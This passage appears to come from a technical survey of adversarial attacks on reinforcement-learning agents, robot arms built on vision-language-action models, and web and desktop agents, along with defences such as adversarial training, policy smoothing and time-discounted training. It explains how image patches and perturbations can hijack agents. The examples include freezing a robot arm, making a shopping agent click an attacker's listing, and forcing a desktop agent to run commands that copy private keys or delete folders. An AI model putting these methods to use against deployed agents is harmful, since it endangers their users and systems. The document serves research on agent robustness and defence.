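| handle-pull-side | 4,442 | 2,198 | 3,617 | 4,268 | 4,193 | 1,426 | 100% |
| door-lock | 3,845 | 640 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 1,906 | 589 | 50% |
| door-unlock | 4,690 | 531 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 391 | 64% |

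On window-close, BIA earned 87% of the target policy's reward in the black-box setting and 89% in the no-box setting, while targeted PGD earned 37%. The no-box version's small advantage is probably chance, since it did slightly worse on the other nine tasks. Yamabe and colleagues explain that seeing the victim's actions adds little because the arm responds predictably, so the change from one state to the next already shows what the victim did.

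Rewards can make an attack look more successful than it was. On drawer-open, BIA earned a third of the target policy's reward without ever opening the drawer. Task completion rates can also mislead, because some tasks are easy to complete by accident. Random noise closed the drawer in 22% of episodes.

SA-RL and BIA did about equally well overall, although SA-RL had the reward function for the attacker's task and BIA had only recordings. The reward function helped on window-close, where SA-RL succeeded every time. PA-AD had both the reward function and the victim's gradients but did worse than SA-RL on most tasks.

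BIA worked almost as well with four recorded episodes as with 20, though one was not enough. The quality of the recordings matters more than their number, since the adversary copies the behavior they show. With recordings of a policy that earned only 803 on window-close, the attacked victim earned 777. Training the adversary took about six hours on one H100 processor, compared with about four for SA-RL. After training, BIA needs one pass through a network per step, whereas targeted PGD took 37 seconds per episode.

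Such an attack can also raise the victim's reward. In a second experiment, Yamabe and colleagues trained simulated walking robots to move at a moderate pace, then used BIA to make them run. A hopping robot's reward rose from 1,405 to 3,198, and a four-legged robot's from 3,027 to 4,423. On a real robot, the moderate pace could be a safety measure.

### Why matching each step fails

Targeted PGD has the same weakness as the myopic attacks that Sun and colleagues criticise, because it matches the victim's action to the target as closely as it can at each step without considering later steps. A perfect match now may lead to a state where no allowed perturbation changes the victim's action. An adversary trained on whole episodes can learn to accept a slightly worse match that keeps the victim easier to steer.

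Yamabe and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. At several points in an episode, targeted PGD left a large gap between the victim's action and the one the attacker wanted. Raising PGD's budget from 0.3 to as much as 10 standard deviations helped on most tasks, but not on drawer-open. On some tasks, PGD with the larger budget still did no better than BIA with a budget of 0.3.

However, their version of PGD is weaker than it could be. It takes 30 steps of $\epsilon/30$, so a reading can reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient points the same way at almost every step. With a budget of 10, each step moves a reading by a third of a standard deviation, which may be too coarse to find a good false observation. Longer steps at small budgets and several random starts might narrow the gap with BIA, but PGD still wouldn't plan ahead.

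### Tasks and inputs that resist control

On window-open, the best attack scored 566 out of 4,508, and none succeeded in more than 12% of episodes. No attack opened the drawer, and locking the door worked at most half of the time. Yamabe and colleagues attribute these poor results to how differently the victim and the target policy behave in these tasks. An attacker can only choose among the actions that the victim would take in some nearby state, and an arm that has learned to push a drawer shut may not pull in any of those states.

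The attack's success can also depend on the starting position. With small budgets on window-close and drawer-close, the attack succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that some starting positions require actions the victim rarely takes.

Image inputs cause a different problem. Yamabe and colleagues deliberately trained agents to only moderate skill in MiniGrid, a simple maze game, then attacked them to try to make them play well. The table gives the mean reward in the smaller maze, first for agents that see their coordinates and then for agents that see a colour image. The attack budget was 0.3 for coordinates and 3/255 for images.

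| Input | No attack | SA-RL | BIA, black-box | PA-AD | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Image | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

PA-AD's success shows that suitable perturbations exist for images, but the black-box attacks fail to find them. The black-box adversary has to choose a value for every pixel, and trial and error is too slow with so many choices. PA-AD's adversary chooses only a few action probabilities, and the attack then uses the victim's gradients to compute the pixel values.

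Black-box attacks on images can still greatly reduce an agent's score. SEBA, an attack by Huang and colleagues that trains a generator of perturbations, cut the score from 34 to 10 in the Atari game Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. It used 400,000 queries to the victim during training, compared with two million for an earlier black-box attack. But these Atari tests measured only the lost score. Making an image-based agent follow a particular policy without access to its gradients is harder, and Yamabe and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

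### Learning an attack from safe behaviour

BIA has to interact with the victim while it learns, even in the no-box setting. The 2026 attack on safe controllers by Fan and colleagues avoids this by training a substitute agent. Its recordings show normal, safe behaviour, whereas BIA's show what the victim should do under attack. The attacker has less control in exchange, with no target policy and accepting any behaviour that leads to states the learned score marks as unsafe.

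Fan and colleagues tested whether the learned score matters or whether any strong disturbance would do. They trained the same kind of score on shuffled labels, so that it could no longer tell safe agents' states from others, and left the rest of the attack unchanged. For this test, they used the victim's own gradients. With a budget of 0.1, the average number of unsafe steps per episode was:

| Task | Random noise | Shuffled score | Learned score |
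|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The learned score did better on every task, which suggests that it does point towards unsafe states. A count of unsafe steps can understate the harm, because a crash ends the episode. As the budget in DroneCircle rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26%, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

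A clear goal also seems to make an attack less dependent on the victim's gradients. On the wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues measured the share of each segment in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. With the victim's gradients, their attack reached 82%, and a simpler attack that changed the robot's action as much as possible reached 84%. With the substitute's gradients, their attack reached 65%, while the simpler one fell to 35%. The tests with the victim's gradients had only five segments each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

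## Image attacks on robots and software agents built on vision-language models

An Atari agent usually learns one game by trial and error. Many newer robots and software agents instead build on vision-language models, which have already learned a lot about images and text and can follow written instructions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket" and outputs a motion for a robot arm. A web or desktop agent takes a screenshot and a request and outputs a command, such as a mouse click.

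Robot policies built on vision-language models mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so an attacker may have no reward to lower and no Q-values for identifying the most harmful action. The attacker also often controls only part of the image, such as one product photo on a web page or a printed sheet on a table.

### The probability of a chosen sequence

A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text or, in some robots, a code for part of a motion. To force a target output $y$ of $K$ tokens, the attacker solves

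$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P\big(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1},\ x+\delta,\ q\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ is the instruction, and $\delta$ is zero outside the part of the image that the attacker controls. Each term is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary targeted attack, with the next token as the target class. Each term also assumes that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens.

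Long targets are harder to force because every token has to be right, just as every action has to be right when an attacker forces an agent to follow a fixed plan. Length matters most when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, each target token only has to be more probable than any other.

### Robots that learn by imitation

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five imitation-learning algorithms on three simulated robot arm tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). For each policy, they computed one universal perturbation that raised the policy's training loss on the recorded demonstrations, then added it to every camera image. They had full access to the policy and could change each pixel by up to 16/256. The table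 gives the share of 150 runs in which the robot completed its task, before and after the attack.

| Algorithm | How it chooses an action | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | Predicts it directly | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | Also uses a memory of earlier images | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | Scores many candidates and takes the best | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
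| Diffusion Policy | Refines random noise into an action | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | Predicts codes for short series of actions | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

IBC resisted the attack on Lift, but it rarely succeeded at the other two tasks even when it wasn't attacked. The abstract's claim of at least a 65% reduction in success is true of the average over the five algorithms, not of each one.

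Perturbations made for one algorithm sometimes worked on another. On the Can task, a perturbation made for Diffusion Policy reduced Vanilla BC's success rate to 1%, while random noise left it at 72%. All five algorithms use the same type of image encoder, which may help the perturbations transfer. The headline figure for the Lift task, an 88% drop in LSTM-GMM's success rate from 95% to 11%, greatly overstates transfer, because random noise alone reduced the rate to 41%.

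These attacks are untargeted, and they require an attacker who can alter the whole camera feed.

### Patches that make a robot arm fail

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action (VLA) model, describes each motion with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and outputs a token for the chosen bin, much as a classifier outputs a label. Neighbouring bins produce almost the same motion, so an attack that only makes the model output a wrong token may have no visible effect.

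*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents an untargeted attack designed to cause large errors. It averages the values of the model's action bins, weighted by the model's probabilities, and pushes this average towards whichever end of the range is farther from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, the attack pushes towards −1. The attacker has access to the model's gradients and pastes a colourful patch into the camera image, with no limit on how much the pixels inside the patch change.

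On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. Patches trained with the new loss raised the failure rate to 100%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary cross-entropy. The new loss had a larger advantage when the patches were made on a different version of OpenVLA, trained on recordings of real robots, and then used on the simulated tasks. These patches caused failure every time with the new loss and about 79% of the time with cross-entropy.

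Their targeted attack uses cross-entropy with a chosen bin as the target. The experiments targeted zero movement, and the arm failed in up to 100% of runs. However, failure rate is a poor measure of a targeted attack. When the target was no rotation around one axis, the arm failed only 67.6% of the time, probably because many of the tasks don't need that rotation. The patch may have stopped the rotation perfectly in runs that counted as unsuccessful attacks, while an arm that moved wildly would have counted as a successful attack.

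Wang and colleagues also tested an untargeted patch on a real UR10e robot arm. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time, and the arm moved erratically.

Later attacks that aim to make robots fail their tasks need less information. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker sees only the first part of the robot's movement and must prepare a fixed patch for the rest. The patch significantly reduced success rates in simulation and on real robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a single patch to transfer between models, and measures the attack's success by the increase in task loss or the change in the robot's actions.

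### Forcing a chosen robot action

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's control over a robot separately from the robot's failures. Its attack, DURA, makes patches that look like ordinary pictures. DURA adds noise to a normal image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. After each step, it adjusts the image to bring the robot's predicted action closer to the attacker's target. With white-box access, it makes this adjustment using the gradients of the robot's model. With black-box access, it tries random variations of the patch and favours those that bring the predicted action closer, which takes about 200,000 queries per patch.

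On OpenVLA in simulation, the white-box patches made the robot fail in every run. The black-box patches made it fail in 79% to 86% of runs, depending on which version of the model Han and colleagues used to make them. An ordinary picture in the same place led to failure in 39.5% of runs, so part of the effect comes just from putting an object in view.

In the test of control, the attacker's goal was to freeze the robot's arm. The robot's action matched this target on 82% of steps with a white-box patch, 67% with a black-box patch and 25% with no patch. The 25% is presumably so high because an arm often holds still during a normal task. Freezing may also be an unusually easy target to sustain, since the robot's next camera image is nearly the same if the arm doesn't move. Making the arm carry out a series of different motions would be a harder test.

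DURA doesn't limit how much pixels can change, but its success depends on the size of the patch. In a white-box test on one group of tasks, a patch covering 2% of the image made the robot fail 77% of the time, and one covering 5% did so 99% of the time.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a Franka robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They also made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have. These tests show that a patch can make a physical robot take an action the attacker chose, but Han and colleagues did not report a success rate over many trials. The attack also did not aim at an end state, such as placing the bread somewhere else.

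### Web agents and their captions

Attacks on software agents more often have a definite goal. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, wrote 200 attack tasks for web agents in VisualWebArena, a test environment with working copies of shopping, classified-ad and discussion sites. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only one image, by up to 16/256 per pixel. The image takes up less than 5% of the page. The attacker might want the agent to add a certain product to the cart or report the wrong colour. An attack succeeds only if a script confirms that the agent has achieved the attacker's goal.

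The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4V or GPT-4o, whose parameters the attacker didn't have. But many such agents first caption each image with a small open model, whose gradients the attacker can compute. Wu and colleagues optimised the image so that this small model would write a caption they had chosen to mislead the larger one. The attack achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message, so the larger model usually received it but did not act on it.

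When the agent doesn't use an open captioner, the attack has to be built on public image encoders and transfer to the agent's model. This attack succeeded 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it worked from the screenshot alone. In a separate synthetic test, enlarging the image relative to the screenshot and removing text that described the original image raised the success rate from 13% to 55%.

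Some agents use a second model that checks the first one's work and can trigger another attempt. With GPT-4o and an open captioner, this check reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the checker received accurate captions. When the checker also received the false captions, the success rate rose to 36%, because the checker sometimes rejected correct work and recommended what the attacker wanted.

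### Exact commands on a desktop

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tried to make a desktop agent output an exact program. The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model whose parameters the attacker had. The attacker altered a region covering about a seventh of the screen, either part of the desktop background or an image in a social media post. One 33-token target program exhausted the computer's memory, and the other, with 52 tokens, opened a website.

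An image optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each image over 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. These images also worked on new requests and screenshots. They succeeded every time when the model always chose the most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens at random.

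In a more realistic test, the agent encountered the image after several steps of an ordinary task. The success rate fell to 67% for the memory attack and 42% for the website attack when the screenshots had not been used in the optimisation and the model chose the most probable token. Success required the model's output to match the target exactly. The figures therefore measure control of the model's output rather than the effects on the computer, although the agent's software would normally run the program.

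### From the model's output to an effect on the computer

The difference between an agent's output and its effect can be large. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*AgentHijack*, 2026) tried to make desktop agents run harmful terminal commands, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder. They placed a 700 by 500 pixel patch on a web page and optimised it using each victim model's own gradients, allowing changes of up to 32 brightness levels. The table gives the results for five open models, with 120 cases each.

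| Model | Wrote the target text | Agent accepted it as the intended action | Command had its intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS wrote the target text every time but never caused the intended damage. Part of the drop between the first two columns may have occurred because Liu and colleagues measured the text offline but the actions in a live browser, which can crop or compress the patch. In a separate test, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions.

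*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack meant to make a shopping or booking agent click on the attacker's listing instead of the one it would otherwise choose. Its design accounts for the steps that turn the agent's output into an action in the browser. Web agents often label the items on a page and answer with a label, such as "click A". The attacker's listing may be A on one visit and C on the next, so an image that always forces "click A" will often select a competitor. WebMirage therefore optimises the image over many arrangements of the page, changing the target label to match the listing's label in each.

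An agent's software typically extracts the command from the model's answer and discards the explanation around it, so WebMirage traces which tokens determine the command and includes only those in the loss. This shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The 91.9% success rate is an average over 2,250 tasks and four agent set-ups, using six open models to which the attacker had full access. The attacker could change each pixel of one image by up to 16/255, and an attack counted as a success only if the browser carried out the click. The strongest earlier attack reached 17.4% by the same measure, although Han and colleagues had to adapt it to a new goal. The test pages were arranged in the same ways as the pages used to optimise the attack, but new arrangements lowered the success rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points on the public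 websites. The SeeAct agent clicked on the attacker's listing 90.0% of the time and went on to complete the purchase or booking 86.9% of the time.

WebMirage probably succeeds more often than the desktop attack partly because its goal is easier. Clicking on a different product takes one action, of a kind the agent was about to take anyway, while running a terminal command takes several actions unrelated to the page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that studies count different events as a success, and recommends separate measurements of the first wrong step, the later interaction and the completed harmful action.

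### Open models and commercial ones

Attacks succeed most often when the attacker has the victim model's parameters. Aichberger and colleagues made one image that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision but transferred poorly to a fourth. WebMirage images transferred to closely related models 81% to 94% of the time, but to models from other families only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time.

This makes commercial agents harder to attack, since their models' parameters are secret. Wu and colleagues did test commercial models, but these date from 2023 and 2024, and the agents built on them were research prototypes running on copies of websites. Han and colleagues used 13 real websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, but replaced the images in their own browser instead of uploading them to the sites. A site might compress or resize an uploaded image, which could weaken the perturbation.

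## Defences for agents

Most defences for reinforcement learning agents are designed to keep the agent's reward high when an attacker falsifies its observations. But an attacker may be able to make a robot take a detour or move too fast without reducing its reward much, so a defence can keep the reward high and still fail to stop the attack.

Some defences don't depend on the attacker's aim. They make the agent's actions less sensitive to its observations, or try to recover the true observation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists defensive distillation as an option for agents, but in classifiers it mostly hid the gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

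### Training against a learned adversary

Agents, like classifiers, can be trained on perturbed inputs, a method called adversarial training. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added perturbed observations to the stored experience from which a DQN agent learns. They chose the perturbations that put the agent's value estimates furthest from their training targets.

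ATLA (2021) replaces these fixed perturbations with an adversary that learns:

1. Keep the agent fixed and train the adversary by reinforcement learning to choose the false observations that lower the agent's total reward the most.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and train the agent to earn reward despite it.
3. Repeat both steps.

PA-ATLA uses the PA-AD attack as the adversary, which makes training more efficient when observations are large. Both methods are slow because they train two networks against each other. In tests by Yamabe and colleagues, training took about 8 hours on one H100 processor, compared with about 2 hours for an undefended agent.

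ATLA trains the agent to resist only an adversary that tries to lower its reward, and it protects poorly against adversaries with other aims. On window-close, where the victim is an arm that has learned to open the window, the attacker's reward was 4,505 without a defence and 4,270 with ATLA. ATLA raised the attacker's reward on four of the ten tasks. It did lower the attacker's reward on handle-pull-side, from 4,268 to 532, but a defender can't know in advance which aims it will block.

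Fan and colleagues found a similar weakness in adversarially trained safe controllers. On CarCircle, with a budget of 0.1, random perturbations caused 0.1 to 15 unsafe steps per episode in the trained controllers, compared with 48 in an undefended one. Their own attack still caused 65 to 72 in the trained controllers. On DroneRun, their attack caused 108 to 259 unsafe steps per episode, and adversarial training cut the reward from 1,137 to 553 when there was no attack.

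They also tried spoiling the recordings used to train their attack, by adding noise or mixing in random behaviour. On DroneCircle this usually weakened the attack, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training an honest imitator. On DroneRun, at budgets up to 0.1, spoiling the recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times more harmful.

Another difficulty is choosing how strong the adversary should be. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the adversary can hide everything during the crossing, no amount of training will get the agent across, but a perturbation weak enough to let it cross may teach it little elsewhere. The method therefore adjusts the perturbation's strength to how critical each state is, so that the task always remains solvable. The resulting agents resisted a wider range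 of perturbations than agents trained with a fixed or randomly chosen strength, and still did well when not attacked. However, this method also uses the agent's own reward to define whether a task is solvable.

### Smoothing the policy

SA-PPO adds a penalty to ordinary PPO training for every observation $s$ at which a small perturbation could change the agent's behaviour:

$$\lambda \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

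Here $B(s)$ is the set of false observations that the defender wants to resist, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same.

The corridor robot moves right with probability 0.9 when it sees square 3 and 0.2 when it sees square 4. The divergence between these two sets of probabilities is 1.15. If training changes the probabilities of moving right to 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.02, and an attacker can only choose a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. But if the robot should go right on square 3 and left on square 4, it now does worse on both, even without an attacker.

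Finding the exact maximum at every training step would take too much computation. SA-PPO instead computes an upper limit on it, using simplified bounds on what each layer of the network can output. This is faster than training an adversary, and SA-PPO took about 4 hours.

Smoothing works against targeted attacks because its penalty doesn't depend on any reward. On the window-close task, it cut the attacker's reward from 4,505 to 485, about the same as the 478 the defended arm earned under random noise.

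### Worst-case and regret methods

WocaR estimates the lowest total reward the agent could receive under attack and trains the agent to raise it, without needing a separate adversary. It also smooths the policy, mainly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward.

RAD minimises regret, the reward an agent loses under attack. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 100 normally and 60 under attack, while another gets 70 and 55. The first is better by WocaR's criterion because its worst-case reward is higher, but the second is better by RAD's because it loses only 15 rather than 40.

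Both methods measure harm by the victim's reward, so they may not protect the states that matter to an attacker with a different aim. Yamabe and colleagues compared them with the other defences by running six attacks on each defended arm. The table gives the reward they list for the best attack. This reward is measured on the attacker's task, so lower is better for the defender. TDRT is Yamabe and colleagues' own defence.

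| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| drawer-close | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| faucet-open | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,358 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| handle-press-side | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 1,928 |
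| door-unlock | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 |

WocaR protected the arm well on window-close, but without an attack the arm earned only 2,879 for its own task, compared with 4,508 for the undefended arm. With RAD, the arm kept nearly all of its own reward there but had almost no protection. RAD's code is not public, so Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own version, which may differ from the original.

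Four entries in this table are lower than the highest result for the same defence and task in the paper's appendix. The difference matters most on handle-press-side, where SA-RL earned 4,067 against TDRT, more than twice the 1,928 listed for the best attack. If the higher figure is right, TDRT gave little protection there. The other three entries are ATLA on window-close (4,378), PA-ATLA on faucet-open (2,832) and TDRT on door-unlock (712). They don't change which defences did best on those tasks.

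### What a reward guarantee leaves open

A certified defence for an agent comes with a proof that its expected reward under attack cannot fall below some value $c$:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}[R] \geq c$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over every attack within the budget. Several of these methods adapt randomised smoothing, in which the agent acts on observations with added noise. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* extends certification to objectives that account for the risk of bad outcomes as well as the average.

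A guaranteed minimum reward does not rule out an attacker steering the agent. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each minute of delay, and a certificate guarantees an average of at least 90. An attacker can still send the robot on a ten-minute detour past a particular shop on every trip without breaking that guarantee. An attack can even raise the victim's reward, as it did when Yamabe and colleagues made walking robots run.

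A reward guarantee helps when the attacker's aim conflicts directly with the agent's task. If a robot arm were guaranteed a high enough reward for opening a window, it would usually open it, so an attacker could not make it close the window instead.

Safety limits are a case where there may be no such conflict. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of agents with the explicit aim of breaking safety limits without reducing the team's reward. Their attack falsifies the observations of a few agents and works in two stages:

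1. Choose the joint action of these agents that most increases the predicted safety cost, assuming that the other agents respond in the way that reduces it most.
2. Find a perturbation within the budget for each attacked agent that brings its action close to the chosen one.

On several benchmarks, the attack caused much higher safety costs than earlier attacks, while the task reward stayed about the same. Neither a lower bound on reward nor an alarm triggered by falling reward would have stopped it.

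A defender could instead certify the safety cost, and Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much an attack can increase it. The bound grows linearly with the perturbation budget and quadratically with the number of attacked agents. But such a bound covers only a quantity the defender has thought to measure.

### A bound on the attacker's gain

Yamabe and colleagues looked for a limit that holds for any aim. Let $R_{\text{tgt}}$ be the reward that expresses what the attacker wants. The defender would like to find the policy that minimises

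$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda \Big( \max_{\nu} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}[R_{\text{tgt}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{tgt}}] \Big)$$

The term in brackets is the most that any attack can add to the attacker's reward. If the attacker only wants to hurt the agent, $R_{\text{tgt}} = -R$, and limiting this term is the same as the usual aim of limiting the agent's loss of reward. Otherwise, the defender doesn't know $R_{\text{tgt}}$ and can't compute the term.

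The defender can, however, compute how much an attack changes the agent's action probabilities. If $\bar{R}_{\text{tgt}}$ is the largest reward the attacker can get in one step, Yamabe and colleagues' theorem states that

$$\left( \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}[R_{\text{tgt}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{tgt}}]}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar{R}_{\text{tgt}}} \right)^2 \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_\pi}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ \pi \circ \nu(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big]$$

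where $d^t_\pi$ gives the probability of each state at step $t$ when there is no attack. The proof has three steps:

1. The attack can change the attacker's average reward only by changing how often the agent takes each action in each state.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits that change by the KL divergence between the attacked and unattacked behaviour.
3. This divergence builds up over the episode from the changes in action probabilities at each step.

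The expectations must be discounted averages per step, as in the proof. Elsewhere the paper defines them as discounted totals, and the inequality can then fail when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The factor $\gamma^t$ gives early steps more weight. An action changed early can affect more of the episode than one changed late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, step 500 has a weight of only 0.007. This weighting assumes that the attacker also values early rewards more than late ones. An attacker who wants a car to stop at a certain crossing, however late in the trip, has no reason to discount this way.

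The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. The divergence in the smoothed corridor was 0.02. If an attack caused that divergence at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound would allow the attacker's average reward to rise by 20 times $\bar{R}_{\text{tgt}}$, but if rewards are not negative, the average can never rise by more than $\bar{R}_{\text{tgt}}$. The theorem is still useful because it explains why smoothing works whatever the attacker's aim and shows where to apply it. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no certified guarantee.

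### Time-discounted training

Time-discounted robust training (TDRT) uses SA-PPO's penalty but multiplies it by $\gamma^t$:

$$\lambda \sum_t \gamma^t \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_t)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

(The printed algorithm adds this penalty to the objective it maximises, which would make the policy more sensitive. The penalty should have a minus sign.)

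The policy does not receive the time step as an input, so its smoothness can't depend directly on the time step. Instead, the policy becomes smoother in the kinds of states that occur early in an episode and stays more flexible in those that occur only later. Yamabe and colleagues expected this to preserve more of the agent's performance on its own task than uniform smoothing, which restricts the policy in every state.

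TDRT cut the attacker's reward on window-close to 482, almost the same as SA-PPO's 485. It also limited the attacks that make walking robots run. With TDRT, the Behaviour Imitation Attack (BIA) raised the hopping robot's reward only from 1,310 to 1,481, compared with 3,198 without a defence. The SA-RL attack still raised it to 2,190.

The defence also partly worked on images. In the small MiniGrid maze, PA-AD raised the TDRT agent's reward only from 0.43 to 0.58, compared with 0.92 for the undefended agent.

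### The 28.2% gain over uniform smoothing

Yamabe and colleagues report that TDRT performs 28.2% better than SA-PPO on the original task, with comparable robustness. This figure is the mean of the percentage gains on ten tasks. The median is about 13%, and two very large gains account for most of the difference. For five of the tasks, the table shows the arm's reward on its own task without an attack and the attacker's best reward from the main comparison.

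| Attacker's task | Own reward, SA-PPO | Own reward, TDRT | Gain | Attacker's reward, SA-PPO | Attacker's reward, TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer-close | 2,156 | 4,237 | 96.5% | 4 | 4,860 |
| door-unlock | 2,017 | 3,680 | 82.5% | 787 | 691 |
| handle-press-side | 3,226 | 4,321 | 33.9% | 1,888 | 1,928 |
| door-lock | 2,299 | 2,769 | 20.4% | 478 | 487 |
| window-close | 4,367 | 4,412 | 1.0% | 485 | 482 |

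The largest gain is on drawer-close, where TDRT gives no protection. The attacker earned 4,860 against TDRT, slightly more than against an undefended arm, and only 4 against SA-PPO. The reward an arm keeps on its own task should not count in a defence's favour if the defence doesn't resist the attack. Handle-press-side may be a similar case, given the conflicting figure of 4,067. Without these two tasks, the mean gain is 19% and the median about 10%.

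The door-unlock result is much better evidence for TDRT. The defence kept almost all of the undefended arm's reward of 3,845, and the attacker earned slightly less against TDRT than against SA-PPO.

Both methods used $\lambda = 0.3$ in this comparison, but SA-PPO may need a weaker penalty. On window-open, SA-PPO with $\lambda = 0.1$ was as robust as TDRT and earned 4,219 on its own task, which reduces TDRT's advantage from 7% to about 4%.

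TDRT did not protect the agent on drawer-close at any $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 0.5, and the attacker always earned at least 4,592. SA-PPO stopped the attack when $\lambda$ was 0.2 or more, but its own reward fell to about half. At 0.1, SA-PPO kept most of its own reward but gave no protection. TDRT may have failed because an attacker can wait until the penalty has faded and then push the drawer shut, which takes little time.

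### Detection by predicting the next frame

An agent knows what it has just seen and done, so it can often predict what it should see next. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) uses this to detect false frames:

1. Predict the current frame from earlier frames and the actions the agent took.
2. Run the policy on both the predicted frame and the one that arrived.
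3. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, report an attack and act on the predicted frame.

The detector can in principle catch targeted attacks, because any perturbation that forces a different action makes the two sets of probabilities differ. It reliably recognised attacks on several frames in a row, and did better than strong detectors designed for image classifiers.

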